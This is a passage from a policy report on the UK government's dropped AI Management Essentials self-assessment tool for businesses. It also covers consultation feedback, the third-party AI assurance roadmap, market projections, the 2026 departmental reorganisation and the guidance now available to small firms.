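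Most respondents accepted that DSIT's purchasing proposal could harm competition. ICAEW expected small firms to score lower, receive longer lists of improvements and have less money to carry them out. Ringland thought larger suppliers would simply point to the international standards they already met. Brown disagreed, arguing that vendors ought to provide this information anyway, and Sands noted that requiring ISO/IEC 42001 would be far more onerous. Part of this disagreement is about whether to consider only the work of filling in the questionnaire, which would not take long, or also the work of setting up the processes it covers, which could be expensive. The proposal would have required both.

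The other main objection was that nobody would check the answers. ICAEW pointed out that businesses could answer yes to everything whether or not they had the processes. Brown expected superficial answers unless purchasing teams had the expertise to interpret them, and the LGA said many councils' teams lack it. Without checks, the requirement could have hurt honest firms most, since a small supplier that admitted it had done no impact assessment might lose a contract to one that falsely claimed it had.

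Respondents suggested several remedies:

- **Tiers and phasing.** Some told DSIT that the requirements should depend on the size of the supplier or the value of the contract, with extra time for small firms. CIPL wanted them to depend on risk, and to be voluntary for the lowest-risk systems.
- **Checks.** DSIT reported calls for some form of audit. The LGA wanted suppliers to upload evidence and independent assessors to verify the answers for high-risk uses, with public purchasing bodies coordinating the work.
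- **Certificates.** ICAEW thought certification might be more effective than self-assessment. CIPL wanted the government to accept certificates for other recognised standards in place of AIME.
- **Help.** ICAEW suggested cheaper access to advisers, as the National Cyber Security Centre already offers for cyber security.

These proposals would have been hard to combine. Checks would cost small suppliers money, which the tiers were meant to save them. Accepting other certificates would mostly help companies that could already afford them. CIPL's risk tiers fit the purpose better than tiers based on size, because a two-person company can sell a council a system that affects thousands of residents. But Cripps participants with experience of government contracts said tailored approaches were unheard of.

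None of the remedies would have dealt with AI added after the contract is signed. The LGA said councils' existing suppliers were increasingly adding AI to their platforms, often without a new procurement process. A check made at purchase would miss these systems.

### The comparison with Cyber Essentials

DSIT had loosely based AIME's planned format on the readiness tool that helps firms prepare for the Cyber Essentials scheme. Cripps participants thought the readiness tool was much easier to use than AIME, with explanations beside the questions and "Action Points" that appear as soon as the user answers.

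A firm applying for the basic Cyber Essentials certificate assesses itself, and an independent certification body then verifies the assessment, according to GCA's *Framework Schedule 9 (Cyber Essentials Scheme)*, a document for government contracts. One small business owner in the Cripps group liked AIME's layout but asked "why would I bother with it?" if there was no certificate at the end.

Government buyers require Cyber Essentials only for some contracts, as Lucy Mccormack of the Crown Commercial Service, a government purchasing body, explains in guidance for small suppliers. *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme*, a UK government procurement policy note, forbids a "blanket approach". Buyers should ask for the certificate, or equivalent controls, only where this is relevant to the contract, proportionate and necessary to manage the risk, and they should take care not to deter small firms from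 bidding. This policy is close to what CIPL wanted for AIME and shows that a tailored requirement was at least possible in principle.

It would not have satisfied the LGA, however. In an earlier note on the scheme, the UK Government applied the policy to central departments, their agencies and other public bodies, and the NHS, and let the rest of the public sector decide whether to follow it. A requirement for AIME with the same scope would not have applied to councils.

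Cyber Essentials also shows how slowly such schemes can spread. ICAEW cited a DSIT survey which found that, after ten years, a tenth of organisations had heard of the scheme and a fifth had controls in all five of the areas it covers. Both figures were lower for small and medium-sized firms. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least half of those with the controls had never heard of the scheme, so it can't account for all of them. AIME would have started with no certificate and, unless the procurement plan went ahead, no contracts that required it.

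AIME answers would probably also have been harder to check than Cyber Essentials answers. Cyber Essentials covers basic technical controls against common internet threats, and an assessor can compare a firm's answers with a clear list of those controls. An AIME assessor would have had to judge whether a company's definition of fairness was a good one, and the consultation's respondents did not agree on what fairness meant.

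## Why was the tool dropped, and what has UK policy done since?

DSIT decided not to publish AIME, and so not to require it of government suppliers. It announced this in *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025), which is dated December 2025 but was not published until 6 February 2026, a year after the consultation closed. The decision appears in one sentence near the end, in the answer on procurement. The executive summary mentions only a plan to "refine our approach", so a reader who stopped there might have expected a new version.

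DSIT dropped AIME mainly because it judged the tool too broad. It had written one questionnaire for organisations of every size, whether they built AI or only used it, and concluded from the responses that these users needed different things. It also thought that other support for adopting AI already existed. Its main example was BridgeAI, a programme from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. DSIT preferred to point each organisation to a suitable resource rather than offer one tool for all.

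In place of AIME, DSIT promised guidance in plainer language for SMEs that deploy AI, covering only the basics of governance. It made weaker commitments to "explore" templates and online tools, and to "consider" case studies and technical guidance on monitoring risks. It set no date for any of this. DSIT also became less definite about the main guidance within the same document, first writing that "we plan to" develop it and later referring to "any work we undertake".

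DSIT refused outright to have the tool link to specific laws and standards, as some respondents had wanted. It replied that there were too many of them and that they changed too quickly. The EU AI Act illustrates the problem, since its high-risk duties were postponed less than six months after DSIT's reply. But small firms may need this information more than anything else. DSIT noted in its *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) that policy and regulatory uncertainty came up in nearly 60% of responses to a government review of technology adoption, partly because firms were unclear about the current rules. A web page listing the main laws would need regular corrections, but maintaining it would be less work than having every small firm look up the laws for itself.

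### Did the feedback call for withdrawal?

Respondents found one questionnaire for everyone too broad, but they asked DSIT to add separate routes through it rather than drop it. They pointed out that DSIT's planned decision tree could send different firms to different questions, so the change they wanted fitted the product DSIT intended to build.

There is also some evidence for the format. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has an interactive toolkit that gives small firms short, tailored security tasks. *AI Essentials* (2026), a proposal for an AI version by the cyber security company CyberSmart, reports that NCSC research with 2,500 users found the toolkit prompted more action than static guidance.

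Respondents also asked for concrete recommendations, which were among their main requests. DSIT had always planned to add these after the consultation, so it dropped the tool without having consulted on them.

There is still a reasonable case for dropping the tool. Creating separate routes for developers and users, and for large and small firms, would have meant writing nearly separate questionnaires, each with its own ratings and recommendations. The respondents who approved of the tool were also self-selected, so their approval doesn't show that small firms would have used it. Starting again with a shorter guide for small firms that buy AI was sensible, provided that DSIT went on to write it.

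The argument about existing support is less convincing, because DSIT did not say which of AIME's ten sections that support covered. A grant to try out a CV-ranking service doesn't help a recruitment firm work out how to handle a complaint from a rejected applicant. The support also reaches few firms. CyberSmart cites research by the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) which found that only 4% of businesses that had adopted new technology had received help from a government-funded service. DSIT may have had other reasons for dropping the tool, such as cost, but it did not give any.

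### The roadmap for independent assurance

DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025, five months before it published the decision on AIME. It had announced the roadmap alongside AIME in November 2024 and did not present it as a replacement. AIME was for firms checking themselves, while the roadmap is about independent companies that check other people's AI.

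DSIT identified four problems in this market, starting with quality. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what an assurance firm should test a system against. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers and testing laboratories. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

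Skilled staff are scarce as well, because the work combines machine learning, law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train their own AI auditors, since outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

The third problem was access to information. An assurance firm may need anything from a few documents to the inner workings of a model, and the companies it assesses worry about revealing trade secrets or sharing more than they have to. Small firms also had trouble getting the information they needed to answer AIME's question about their vendors' training data.

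Finally, DSIT thought the UK had too little funding for new assurance methods and too few places where AI developers and assurance firms could work on them together.

DSIT considered three models for improving quality. They differ in who or what would be certified, as the example of a bias audit on a CV-ranking system shows.

| Model | What earns recognition | In the bias audit | DSIT's main reservation |
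|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person | The auditor | It depends on training and qualifications that are still patchy |
| Process certification | A method | The test for bias | It is slow and costly, and experts have not settled on the best methods |
| Accreditation | An assurance firm | The auditor's employer | There are few suitable standards to judge firms against |

DSIT preferred professionalisation, at least in the near term. It worried that process certification would exclude small assurance firms. It cited the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many companies.

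Its other objection to process certification was that a certificate might suggest a consensus on methods where none exists. This is a good point, but it also applies to professionalisation, because anyone who sets an exam for AI auditors has to decide which methods count as correct. DSIT partly allowed for this by putting off professional certification and starting with a code of ethics and a description of the skills required.

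The roadmap contains four actions:

- convene a consortium to prepare for a future AI assurance profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics;
- develop a skills and competencies framework with the consortium;
- map the information that assurance firms need from their clients, as a basis for guidelines;
- set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, opening for applications in spring 2026.

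The fund is roughly twenty times the size of DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits, one of them in recruitment. But DSIT designed the fund for the risks of highly capable AI systems, although it also said it would explore using the money to pilot assurance methods at its planned AI Adoption Hubs. Small firms that use ordinary AI products would benefit from the four actions mostly indirectly, through better assurance services they might one day buy.

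### The market projections

DSIT repeated its 2024 estimates of 524 firms and £1.01 billion in gross value added, but it also wrote in the roadmap that its November 2024 analysis had identified 161 UK-based assurance firms. DSIT did not explain the difference, though the smaller number may cover a narrower group.

The projection for 2035 had meanwhile risen from £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion. The lower figure is based on recent growth and implies an increase of about 18% a year from 2024. The higher one implies about 30% a year and assumes that barriers to widespread AI adoption are removed. About two-thirds of the £18.8 billion therefore depends on removing those barriers.

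The roadmap does not show how DSIT calculated the new figure. It lists an economic analysis of the market among its sources, but does not give the growth rates, the barriers DSIT assumed would disappear or the effect of each. Without these, the figure is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

Officials and industry have also quoted the £18.8 billion projection inconsistently. In the roadmap, the minister, Feryal Clark, wrote that the market could reach "over" £18.8 billion, while the government told the UK Parliament on the same day that it could be worth "as much as" that. BCS's announcement of the consortium used the £18.8 billion figure but also quoted Sue Daley of techUK on the market growing six-fold if barriers fall. Growth from £1.01 billion to £18.8 billion would be nearly nineteen-fold. Daley appears to have combined the older projection with the newer one's condition.

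### What has happened to the roadmap

The government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 8 June 2026, in *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. BCS leads it for an initial year. The other core members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The consortium is to produce the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs. The trade association techUK expects a certification scheme to follow, probably starting with AI auditors (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026).

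These organisations know the field well, but some also stand to gain from a new profession. BCS had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and BSI offers an algorithm auditing service. No core member represents small businesses. techUK runs an industry advisory group, which is supposed to include companies that buy AI as well as those that build it.

Work on all three tasks had begun by September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The innovation fund seems to be behind schedule. DSIT had promised a first round in spring 2026, but techUK's programme for an event on 28 September included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

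NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, now also hosts a Centre for AI Measurement. Its job is to develop reliable ways of measuring how AI systems perform, so that customers can compare the results of different assurance firms. This could eventually help with the standards problem that made DSIT wary of process certification.

UKAS accreditation is closer to what AIME covered. In September 2025, UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS assesses the certifier, which in turn assesses the firm, so the firm's customers have some reason to trust the certificate. DSIT described these efforts as limited in scope. They also do little for beginners, who would still have to meet the whole standard.

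### Who is responsible now that DSIT has gone?

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and digital government went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

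The government has not publicly said which department is responsible for AI assurance. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works for both BIST and the Cabinet Office. His official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists his duties in each, and neither list includes AI assurance. In July, Penketh wrote that BCS was "awaiting official confirmation" of which department the consortium would come under. In September, techUK still described it as supported by DSIT.

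BIST is most likely to take on the work, because Narayan's duties there include AI policy and AI adoption across the economy, and the government has always justified assurance as a way to increase adoption. But part of the work may belong to the Cabinet Office, because techUK expected the AI Security Institute to help NPL with innovation and measurement, and the institute is now on the Cabinet Office side.

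Dunlop, of the Institute for Government think tank, argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the changes would cause this kind of confusion. Dunlop thought DSIT had been able to consider AI as a whole, whereas the new minister has responsibilities in two departments and the Government Digital Service is in a third. For AIME's intended users, this means no department has publicly taken over DSIT's promise of simpler guidance.

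### The missing guidance and the alternatives

DSIT did not mention its promised SME guidance in its response on 8 June, though that day's package would have been a natural place for it. The package contained more than £200 million to help companies adopt AI, half of it for BridgeAI. The government said this would include support with skills and AI assurance, but DSIT described the £100 million fund as grants for testing advanced AI tools in working businesses, with a focus on the sectors in its industrial strategy. DSIT also announced an advisory AI Growth Lab, starting with legal services, to give firms practical information on using AI within the rules.

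Two proposals in the plans published alongside the package come closer. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) describes a framework to help digital and technology firms deploy AI responsibly, and a quick security check for professional and business services firms that are new to AI. Each is for a single sector, and both came from independent industry champions, whose plans are not government policy.

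The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the latest offer for small firms on 1 December, in *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026). Seventeen technology and finance companies are providing discounts, training and coaching, and the department recommends the NCSC's free security toolkit. The offer may well persuade more small firms to use AI, which would make guidance on managing it more useful.

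Three web searches on 6 December 2026 did not find the promised guidance, though they were not exhaustive. The FSB has continued to ask for something similar. Business News Wales reported that the FSB had called on the new AI minister to give small firms "practical guidance and support" and clear answers on data, ownership of AI-generated content and who is responsible when things go wrong.

Meanwhile, a small firm has to put together its own guidance from several sources:

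- The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* is free and has a chapter of key actions for organisations, though it dates from February 2024.
- The Information Commissioner's Office has guidance on data protection, which is the best place to start for any system that makes decisions about people.
- The NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit covers basic security, but not fairness or human oversight.
- A free charter to help SMEs manage AI risks has been available since November, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026).
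- A firm whose customers want independent proof can seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and can use CertCheck, a UKAS service, to look for an accredited certifier.

The AIME draft is also still online, on a DSIT page that marks the consultation as concluded. A recruitment firm could use it as a free checklist. It could ignore the skip rules to see every question, and add its own questions about staff training and who can overrule the CV ranker. The firm should not tell customers that it has "passed" AIME, because the draft has no pass mark and no official status.
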